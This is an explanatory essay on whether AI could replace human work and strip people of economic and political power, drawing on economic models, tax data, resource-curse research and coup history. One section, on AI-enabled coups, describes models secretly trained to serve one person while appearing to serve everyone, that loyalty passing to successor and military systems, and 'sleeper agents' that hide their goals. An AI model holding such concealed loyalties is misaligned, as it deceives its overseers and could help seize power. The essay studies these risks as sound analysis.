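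If AI were replacing workers on a mass scale, output per hour would almost have to grow faster too, unless total output were falling. Several years of productivity growth at 4% or more, with working hours shrinking in the occupations most exposed to AI, would be strong evidence of replacement. Faster productivity growth with steady hours would fit better with AI helping workers produce more.

The most important evidence is what happens to people after they lose a job to AI. The first link fails if they keep finding new work at similar pay. Economies destroy jobs all the time, so a rise in layoffs alone wouldn't show that AI is reaching new jobs as quickly as old ones. Every two years the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys Americans who have lost long-held jobs and asks whether they have found another and what it pays. If people from occupations exposed to AI took longer to find work in each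 successive survey, and accepted larger pay cuts when they did, AI might be reaching new jobs that quickly.

The best evidence for the sceptical side would be AI capability that keeps rising while the employment figures stay the same. If agents completed 80% of the freelance projects for three years at a fraction of the human price, while the gap for young workers stayed near 19% and unemployment near 4%, it would be hard to keep attributing this to delays. Either something would be stopping employers from replacing people, or the projects would be a poor guide to jobs.

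The next recession may provide more evidence about AI's effect on jobs than several years of steady growth. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that the United States lost most of its routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, in and around recessions, and that those jobs didn't return afterwards. Firms that had put off reorganising did it when they had to cut costs anyway. If AI follows the same pattern, employment could look normal for years and then fall in exposed occupations within a few quarters. An ordinary recession would also cause layoffs, so a better sign of AI's effect would be whether employers hire again once sales recover.

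## What economic models say about wages when AI can do most work

No economy has had AI that can do most work, so job statistics can't show what would happen to pay. Economists have to use models, and the models seem to contradict each other. In some, automation makes workers several times richer, and in others it leaves them with almost none of the economy's income. Much of the difference depends on whether AI can do most tasks or practically all of them.

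### Tasks, machines and new work

Most of these models break production into tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, weaving, accounting and sales, and a firm can use a person or a machine for each. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three things that can happen as technology improves. Machines displace people from some tasks, which reduces workers' share of national income (the labour share). Production gets cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that machines can't yet do. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, as programming did while computers were taking over clerical work.

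Total pay equals output times the labour share, so if automation reduces the labour share from 60% to 54%, total pay rises only if output rises by more than 11%. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service that replaces staff without being much better or cheaper. A machine that does a job for 5% less displaces as many people as one that does it for 90% less, but frees far less money to spend on other people's work.

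Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced demand for American labour by about 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Growth in total pay per head of population fell from 2.5% to 1.3% a year, partly because of this change and partly because productivity grew more slowly. They infer both effects indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs don't explain, so an industry whose firms had gained market power could look like one that had automated.

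New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz model the case where people can't. In what they call worker-replacing technical change, a machine can do everything a worker does. Output is then *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *L* is the number of workers, *M* is the number of machines that can do workers' jobs, and *K* is other capital, such as buildings and ordinary equipment. Adding a machine lowers the wage just as adding a worker would, because both compete for the same jobs.

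But if markets are competitive and doubling all the inputs doubles output, the new machine's owner earns exactly what the machine adds to output. Everyone else's combined income stays the same, so the owners of *K* gain whatever workers and the owners of earlier machines lose. In principle, a government could tax that gain and compensate the workers in full.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how wages and the labour share can move in different directions:

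*Y* = [*aK*^0.5 + (1 − *a*)*L*^0.5]^2

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (all machines, including AI), *L* is labour, and *a* is the weight on capital. The exponents give an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that machines can stand in for people fairly easily. With *L* fixed at 1, a competitive employer pays a worker what a little more labour would add to output:

*w* = ∂*Y*/∂*L* = (1 − *a*)[*aK*^0.5 + (1 − *a*)]

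When *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5, so workers get 50% of output. If *K* rises to 100, output rises to 30.25 and the wage to 2.75. Workers then earn 5.5 times as much as before, but their share of output falls to about 9%.

If automation also raises *a* to 0.95, output triples again, to about 91, but the wage falls to about 0.48 and the labour share to about 0.5%. Workers then earn slightly less than the original wage of 0.5, when there was a hundredth of the capital. This happens only at extreme values of *a*. At *a* = 0.9 the wage is still 0.91, and it falls below 0.5 only when *a* passes about 0.947.

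Changing *a* is a crude stand-in for automation. It is a weight in a formula rather than a count of tasks, and no firm in the example chooses between a person and a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model tracks the fraction of tasks that people do, here called *g*. If people and machines are equally good at every task, and each group spreads itself evenly over its own tasks, the same elasticity of 2 gives

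*Y* = [(*gL*)^0.5 + ((1 − *g*)*K*)^0.5]^2

In this version, the wage is 1 with no machines. With *K* = 100, it is 5.5 when half of the tasks are automated and about 2.2 when 95% are. Automating more tasks still cuts pay by more than half, but workers earn more than they did without machines.

The elasticity also matters, and 2 is probably too high. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1. The wage level has a separate threshold, so AI can raise wages while lowering the labour share.

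### Why a smaller share can come with higher pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that rich countries should expect further automation to lower labour's share of income while raising wages. The average wage equals the labour share λ times output per hour *y*, or *w* = λ*y*. Automation that lowers λ by 1% would cut the wage by 1% if *y* stayed the same, but it also raises *y*. If *y* rises by more than 1%, the wage rises.

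They prove that the share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. In the first formula above, wages are highest when workers get everything if *K* = 1, and when they get about 11% if *K* = 100, because a higher share would then leave most of the capital poorly used.

Autor and Kausik then fitted a similar formula to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to about 26 years of data from eleven other rich countries. In all twelve countries, they estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. By their estimate, the falling share accounted for about 16% of American wage growth over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

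The theorem is sound, but the estimates need more caution. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the gain from a fall in labor's share depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in cents instead of dollars would add about 4.6 to that logarithm and change the estimated gain. They also assume that markets are competitive and that the share falls because of innovation or investment. If it falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

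Autor and Kausik's estimates also cannot show what near-total automation would do. The American labour share fell from about 68% to 58% between 1987 and 2019, still far from 1%. In their identity, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, so for a given amount of capital per worker, there must be a point beyond which a lower share means lower pay. They warn that a higher average wage can hide falling wages in some sectors, and that concentrated wealth could add to political risks such as the resource curse. They cite Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund, as a counterexample.

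### How compute could cap wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens once AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. The model has two premises. For every kind of work there is some finite amount of compute, α, that does as much as one person does in an hour. And the total amount of compute, *Q*, keeps growing without limit. If people put *L* hours into some kind of work and firms put *q* units of compute into it, the amount done is

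*X* = *L* + *q*/α

The cap on wages follows in a few steps. Let *A* be the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of compute. Copying an hour of someone's work takes α units, and those units could have produced *A*α elsewhere. No employer will pay more than *A*α for the hour, because compute would do the work for less. If AI is already doing some of the same work and people charge less than *A*α, employers gain by hiring people and moving the compute to something else, and their competition for workers pushes the wage up to *A*α. So

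*W* = *A*α

where people and AI do the same work, and *W* is at most *A*α where only people do it. If an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 40 units of compute and each unit is worth $0.50, the bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour. If a better algorithm needs only 10 units, the cap falls to $5.

Workers who can do several kinds of work choose the one that takes the most compute to copy. Adding everyone up, and assuming that the economy can't grow without more of every kind of work, output is

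*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σα*L*)

In Restrepo's end state, each worker adds as much to output as a few more chips would. More machines made each worker more productive before AGI, but they no longer do, because machines can already do everything the worker does. Since *Q* grows and Σα*L* doesn't, the labour share approaches zero. The task formula in the last example gives the same result. Once machines can do every task, output is *K* + *L* and the wage is 1, whether *K* is 100 or a million.

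How far away this is depends partly on how much compute AI needs to do a person's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, they would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But nobody knows whether AI needs as much compute as a brain to do the same work, and a program that does one job well may need far less.

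### Jobs without a share in growth

Restrepo expects many people to keep working. Because compute is scarce, firms use it where it is worth most and leave some work to people whose wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and gives hospitality, crafts and academic economics as possible examples. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result about jobs, though neither result means that the jobs pay well. It finds that people can stay employed even where AI is more productive at every task, because firms choose based on the relative price of people and AI.

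Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. Suppose 1% of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced what they would have produced before it existed. If that were worth more than their wages in the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left. That can't happen in a competitive economy that already produces as much as possible, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

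In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from here on. They argue that today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so future wages should not be compared with wages in an economy with no AI. Both sides can be right in the task example, where the wage is 1 with no machines, 5.5 with half of the tasks automated and 1 again once machines can do everything. The wage never falls below its starting level, as Restrepo's theorem requires, but it ends more than 80% below its peak.

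The loss could be sudden. Restrepo distinguishes a transition in which compute is scarce from one in which it is plentiful and firms are waiting for algorithms that work. In the first, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise, although pay in some occupations falls for periods. In the second, firms adopt a method as soon as it works. People whose skills AI can't yet copy may earn a great deal, but when a method covers the last task that a group of workers could still do, they lose the extra pay their scarcity brought, and their pay drops to the compute cap.

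### The bottleneck objection

The most important objection is that AI may be extremely good at most tasks and still need people for the rest. A drug company gains little from designing a thousand new molecules a day if it can test only ten a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks like testing weak links. In their study of American growth, capital's productivity at individual tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's, so the economy gained by moving tasks from people to machines. According to a Princeton summary of their talk (2026), they attribute about half of past growth to automation, but automation can also create bottlenecks and spread capital thinly over more tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

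If tasks can't easily substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and AI makes some of them free, output rises by only about 2% (1/0.98) when those tasks accounted for 2% of spending. It rises by 67% when they accounted for 40%, and twentyfold when they accounted for 95%. Most of the gain comes only once AI has made free the tasks that accounted for nearly all spending, which helps explain why economists can be impressed by AI and still forecast modest growth.

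Bottlenecks are good for wages as long as people are the bottleneck. The table below uses the task version of the worked example with *K* = 100, and compares tasks that substitute easily for one another (an elasticity of 2) with tasks that don't (0.5). In every case, the wage without machines would be 1.

| Tasks automated | Wage, elasticity 2 | Labour share | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Labour share |
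|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 9% | 3.9 | 99% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3% | 30.5 | 55% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2% | 18.8 | 22% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |

When tasks are poor substitutes for one another and machines do 90% of them, output depends heavily on the tenth that people still do, and people earn about 30 times what they would without machines. That multiple is almost 19 when machines do 95% of tasks but only about 1 at 99%, because so many people are then competing for so few tasks that their work is no longer scarce. At 99%, how easily tasks substitute for one another hardly affects wages.

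The example overstates many people's wages because it assumes anyone can do any of the remaining tasks. If the last tenth of tasks included surgery and plumbing but not translation, surgeons and plumbers would collect most of the gains, while translators would need years to retrain.

The main dispute is over whether the bottlenecks will last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and suggests that the underlying disagreement may be about how general AI will be. Annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's main scenarios, while the post forecasts at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links.

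Restrepo's model has bottlenecks too, but all of them are eventually automated. If AI can do a task with a finite amount of compute, a rising wage for that task eventually makes automating it cheaper than hiring people. The 30-fold wage in the table would be an enormous incentive to automate the last tenth. Bottlenecks can therefore protect wages permanently only if AI can't do the work with any amount of compute. Whether such work exists depends on AI's future capabilities, which can't be inferred from growth data from before AI.

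### Demand for people, materials and slow investment

Some work may be impossible to copy because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort and achievement people pay to watch. They add that richer people spend more of their money on health care, education and entertainment. Restrepo replies that enough compute may make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient who prefers a human therapist to a mediocre chatbot might still accept a chatbot that was always available and better than any human.

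If some customers insist on being served by people, their spending sets a floor under labour's share of income. Suppose output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on services that only people can provide. If all of that money went to the workers, their total pay would equal today's entire output, nearly twice what workers now receive. Even a modest preference for human service could therefore keep average pay high. But the AI's owners would have the most to spend, so workers' incomes would depend on what those owners wanted.

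Physical limits may do less to protect workers. Thompson and colleagues note that shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth even after AGI arrives. Such shortages would slow the spread of AI, but they also undermine Restrepo's proof about total wages, because people who left for a zone without AGI would have to bid against data centres for land and energy. If a worker earned $100 a day and the cost of food, housing and power rose from $60 to $90, the money left over would fall from $40 to $10. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages plus income from land and other scarce resources would still rise in total, though a worker who owns none of these resources could still be worse off.

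Investment may also be slow. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, though the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that computers could already do. In it, Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year.

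If hardware stalls, wages could stay well above their level in Restrepo's end state for a long time. But better algorithms can make up for slow hardware progress. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, algorithmic progress in language models from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. A more efficient algorithm can also do a person's work with less compute, which lowers the cap on that person's wage.

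### A simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) combines several of these forces in one simulation with 2,000 simulated households, where every payment must be income for someone. Machines do half of the tasks at the start. By the end, they do about 95% of the tasks in routine work and 99% in cognitive work.

Even so, the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, and at about 60% if new tasks roughly keep pace with automation. These figures are far higher than the 0.5% in the worked example, partly because machines in the simulation are poor substitutes for the people who work alongside them (an elasticity of 0.6), and partly because capital never becomes as abundant as in the example.

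The results for unemployment vary much more. If no new tasks appear and most displaced work leads to job losses instead of lower pay, nearly half the workforce is unemployed. With plenty of new tasks and fewer job losses per displaced task, unemployment settles between 10% and 20%. The fraction of displaced work that becomes unemployment is an assumption, and varying it within a plausible range changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. The simulation is therefore better evidence that new tasks matter a great deal than for any particular unemployment rate.

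Wossnig acknowledges several limits to the simulation. The pace of automation is an input, so the simulation can't show whether AI will get that far. The model assumes that output always stays at its potential, so it can't produce a slump where people who have lost their jobs spend less and other firms then lay off staff too. Its parameters also come from the economy before AI changed it. Wossnig recommends trusting the direction of the results more than their size.

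### How much depends on AI doing nearly everything

Workers can lose much of their share of income long before AI does everything. In the worked example, their share falls from 50% to 9% solely because capital becomes abundant, even though wages rise and there is no further automation. Some groups can also lose pay early if machines take over their most valuable tasks and they can't move to other tasks. Pay can grow slowly for decades if machines displace people faster than new tasks appear, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate happened in the United States after 1987.

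The more drastic results need much stronger conditions. Compute would limit everyone's wages only if AI could do every kind of work people could earn a living from, including new kinds and those where customers now prefer a person. The labour share would approach zero only if compute also kept growing. A few lasting exceptions could keep average pay high if enough people could do that work. Before AI can do every kind of work, living standards for workers in general could fall only if something else went wrong, such as a long slump, growing market power among employers, or competition with machines for land and energy.

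The third link in the argument that mass replacement would be a catastrophe is that income leaves workers. So this is much more likely to be true of their share of income than of their standard of living, but a falling share may be enough for the argument to continue. If wages doubled while output grew fiftyfold, labour's share of income would fall from 50% to 2%. Workers would be twice as rich as before, but even a 100% tax on their pay would raise only 2% of national income, while most rich countries' governments spend more than a third.

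## How people who are no longer needed for work could lose political power

If wages shrank to a tiny part of national income, people could lose political power even if they were richer than ever. This fourth link in the argument has the least direct evidence, because no country has ever been able to run without the work of most of its people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people in such a country would slowly lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it from them.

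### Why institutions serve people at all

The first of the argument's six claims is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. The second is that people keep these institutions useful to them in two ways. They influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and judgement, so whoever runs them has to keep enough people fed, educated and reasonably willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than voting to keep institutions serving people, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

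The argument depends most on the third claim. If AI replaces people's work, that dependence disappears, and voting and buying also lose force. Customers with little income have little to spend, and a government that needs nothing from its voters risks less by ignoring them. The fourth claim is that AI would be better than people at pursuing goals that are already profitable but harmful, such as selling something addictive. The fifth is that people who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep in others, since money can buy political favours. The last is that if all this happened together, people could become unable to control resources or affect outcomes, or perhaps even to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

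The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose political influence, or the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs.

### How the economy could stop responding to people

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to explain why markets produce so much of what ordinary people want. Farmers, shippers, roasters and baristas all help provide the coffee because the customer can pay, and most customers can pay because they earn money by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI does the work, most of the pay for it will go to the AI's owners, and producers will make what the owners want.

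Companies need customers, but that need gives companies as a group a much stronger reason not to replace their workers than it gives any one company. A supermarket chain that replaced its staff would save all of their wages and lose only the part they used to spend in its own shops. If they spent 5% of their pay there, the chain would be 95 cents better off for every dollar of wages it saved, before paying for the machines.

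Companies can also sell to each other. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect cafés and marketing firms to fail as their customers lose their incomes, while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. An electricity company can earn as much from a data centre as from the households it used to supply.

Workers would lose bargaining power before they lost their jobs. If a strike costs an employer $1 million a day and the workers can hold out for 30 days, the employer should accept any demand that costs less than $30 million. If AI can do 90% of the work during the strike, the strike costs $100,000 a day, and the most the workers can extract falls to $3 million. Their bargaining power falls even if the employer never replaces anyone, as long as both sides know it could.

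Expecting AI to replace people can also speed up the replacement. If students believe that AI will do accounting in five years, they have less reason to spend four years studying it, and accountancy firms have less reason to train recruits. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It leaves people with fewer skills than they would otherwise have had, so AI becomes the better choice sooner. Employment law also gives employers a reason to choose AI, because they must provide a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions for people but not for models.

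### What governments get from their people

Governments depend on people for money, soldiers and staff. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because of this dependence.

Governments' dependence on workers is easiest to measure in tax revenue. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, tax revenue averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest level on record. Personal and company income taxes supplied 36.4% of tax revenue in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Company income tax supplied 11.9%, which leaves 24.5% from personal income tax. Social security contributions, which employers and workers mostly pay on wages, supply roughly another quarter. Some personal income tax falls on dividends and pensions, so taxes on work probably supply a little under half of revenue, or about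 16% of GDP. Much of the rest comes from taxes on purchases, which most people make with their wages.

Suppose again that output grew fiftyfold while wages only doubled. At today's tax rates, workers would pay twice as much tax as now, but that would be only about 0.6% of GDP. If the government still collected a third of GDP in tax, less than 2% of its revenue would come from work.

So far, rich countries are relying more on taxing labour. The OECD (2025) reported that social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024, and governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point when a rich state's revenue starts to look like an oil state's, and that hasn't happened yet. But higher taxes on labour also make workers more expensive compared with machines, which gives employers another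 reason to replace them.

Taxes on work can't fully explain why people have votes. The United States gave the vote to nearly all white men before the Civil War, when the federal government got most of its revenue from customs duties.

The need for soldiers may also help explain why rulers have shared power. Britain began conscription in 1916 and gave almost all men the vote in 1918. Drago and Laine give a much older example. In the Bronze Age, bronze was so scarce that a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, but iron could arm a large part of the population, and power then spread more widely. These examples suggest that rulers concede more when they need many fighters. But the United States ended the draft in 1973, and many other democracies have relied on professional armies for decades without taking away anyone's vote. So a democracy can survive after it stops needing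 its people in one way, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could end every such need at once.

Governments also need staff, because a law has little effect until inspectors, judges and clerks apply it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand much of this work to AI, partly to save money and partly to keep up with rival states. Public services might well improve. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to recommend new laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. If the law became too complicated to understand without AI, citizens would find it harder to tell what their government was doing and harder still to object.

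### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a similar argument in terms of incentives. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI replaces people as the source of that money, schools and other investments in people will no longer bring a return, and states and companies will stop making them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. Like Ng, they base their argument on the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil.

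The argument also applies to jobs that only people can do. Parents may always want a human teacher, but in most countries the government pays most teachers, partly because pupils grow up to be taxpayers. Parents' preferences won't keep teachers employed if parents can't pay them and the government no longer has a reason to.

The argument's biggest weakness is that looking after people could become very cheap. If output grew fiftyfold, as in the example, a government could pay its people a sum equal to today's entire national income for 2% of output. Mild goodwill or a mild fear of losing an election might be enough to make it do so. Drago and Laine reply that states compete, so one that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. A cost of 2% seems too small to affect that competition much, but if output had only doubled, the same payment would take half of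 it.

People who lived on such a payment would also have no way to insist on it except through politics. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would have lost their economic influence over the state, which would have gained economic leverage over them.

### What oil did to democracy

The best evidence on governments that don't need their people's taxes comes from oil states. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had become democratic since 1960. Other minerals don't consistently help authoritarian governments survive.

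The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say. Ross cites a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which taxation led them to monitor officials more, while a windfall did not. This suggests that people watch a government more closely when it spends their own money. The experiment doesn't directly test the intelligence-curse claim that rulers lose interest in their people.

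In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed the whole pattern. Countries differ in many lasting ways that could affect both their reliance on oil and their politics, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that growing reliance on resources did not go with more authoritarian government. Many versions of their analysis even suggested that resources helped democracy.

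Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, and foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

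Haber and Menaldo had also classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as unharmed or even helped by their resources, since most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy, which seems a convincing answer to their argument. Ross had defended the resource curse for years, so it helps that another team, whose work he cites, also found that oil hindered democracy only after about 1980.

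The timing suggests that oil strengthened autocrats only when their governments received the profits. AI profits now go mainly to companies, most of them in the United States and China. A government that taxed such companies heavily could come to resemble an oil state. A government with no AI companies to tax might lose its revenue from taxing work and have nothing to replace it. That would leave it poor and dependent on foreigners, which is a different problem from the one Drago and Laine describe.

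Oil also runs out, so researchers can check whether the effect reverses. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the trend among these countries. Where production peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased, and elections became more competitive. Scores had not been rising faster than the trend before the peak, which makes it more likely that the loss of oil money caused the change. But as Drago and Laine point out, AI income may never run out.

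Evidence that oil harms existing democracies is much weaker. Some studies that Ross reviewed found that oil makes them more stable, others found no such benefit, and a few suggest it harms only democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 oil countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not where it was already strong. If AI income works like oil income, it is more likely to help keep China's government in power than to end democracy in the United States.

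Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil didn't harm. Drago and Laine report that it gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil, and it still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Oil income is also unsteady. Norway's revenue from company taxes, much of which comes from oil and gas producers, fell by 2.2% of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*. So Norway still has good financial reasons to keep its people educated and working, and its success doesn't show how a democracy would fare without those reasons.

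Only some autocrats with oil money have looked after their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare*. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear subversion, as Oman's rulers did in the 1960s and 1970s.

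Omanis got better health care but little political power, which is close to relative disempowerment. On this account, they got the better care because they could still threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

### People who can refuse an order

Even a ruler who hires foreigners to pump oil still needs guards, who may disobey orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

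Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In this report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what could happen if leaders no longer needed people to work for them. They identify three risk factors that could make coups easier, even in established democracies.

One way people could lose political power is through AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want robot soldiers to obey presidential orders. Developers might train the robots to follow both the president and the law without deciding which comes first, and in a war scare there might be no time to decide. In the civil service, loyal AI could replace officials who might otherwise refuse an order or expose it.

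The head of an AI company could also order its AI systems to train the next model to serve him or her personally while appearing to serve everyone else. That model could train its successors the same way, and the secret loyalty might eventually spread to military systems. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the best AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. In future, a few executives or officials might control models that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They could use these models to attempt a coup even if the government and army had not adopted AI.

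All three factors require AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. Some of the report's scenarios also involve robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet. But a plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Once in power, the new rulers could use AI workers to break strikes, and later to replace even their own supporters.

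Human soldiers don't always prevent abuses. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army sent the troops in under other commanders. Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, and an AI that reliably refused them could be safer than a conscript who obeys out of fear.

Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same decision, so replacing human commanders with them could make a coup easier. Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten units obey, and each human commander independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If copies of one model run all ten units and always decide alike, the same 30% chance of refusing leaves a 70% chance that all ten obey. The difference would be smaller in practice because real commanders influence each other. It is still a good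 reason to follow Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person control too much of it.

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, less than 1% of its labour force, so a government could replace all of them with AI while most people still earned good wages.

### Pensioners and children

The obvious objection to this argument is that people seem able to keep their rights without being useful. Most people over 70 don't work, yet rich democracies let them vote and pay them pensions. Governments also spend heavily on young children, who don't work either.

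People who work have reasons to protect children and retired people. Children have parents who vote, and most children will work one day. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many would have to support their own parents if pensions stopped. If AI did nearly all the work, children would no longer be future workers, and most people would be as dependent on the state as their relatives.

A harder test is how societies have treated people who were never expected to work. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom its propaganda had portrayed as a burden. Protests by relatives and clergy helped to end the centralised programme, but the killing continued less openly. Since then, disabled people in democracies have gained many rights, including those who can't work at all. Economic need can't explain why people who can't work gained rights,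 so moral beliefs and campaigning must have played some part. But these societies still needed most of their members, so their example can't show how a society would treat people if it needed almost none of them.

The reply's strongest point is that a pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's. If AI replaced most workers, people without jobs would be a majority, with a strong reason to vote for taxes on AI companies and their owners. Losing their jobs would not by itself stop them from winning. To stop them, someone would have to rig the election, ignore the result or manipulate the voters.

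Rigging an election or ignoring its result usually takes the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. This protects the political power of pensioners today, and it would protect that of unemployed people too, as long as humans still held those official and military jobs. Whether AI replaces the much smaller number of people who count votes and command troops may therefore matter more for political power than how many other workers it replaces.

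## Replacement outside paid work: culture, companionship and decisions

People who had lost their jobs could vote themselves a secure income if the votes were counted honestly, but they rely on friends, teachers, journalists and others to decide what they want and to find people who want the same. If AI filled most of those roles, people could keep their incomes and votes while AI, or whoever trained it, shaped what they voted for. If AI also replaced officials, people could lose someone who might listen to a complaint and make an exception.

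### How ideas have depended on people

Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about culture, which for them includes beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have needed living people to carry them. This has limited the harm they could do, because a community ruined by its beliefs would lose out to its neighbours and the beliefs would disappear with it. For example, the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful.

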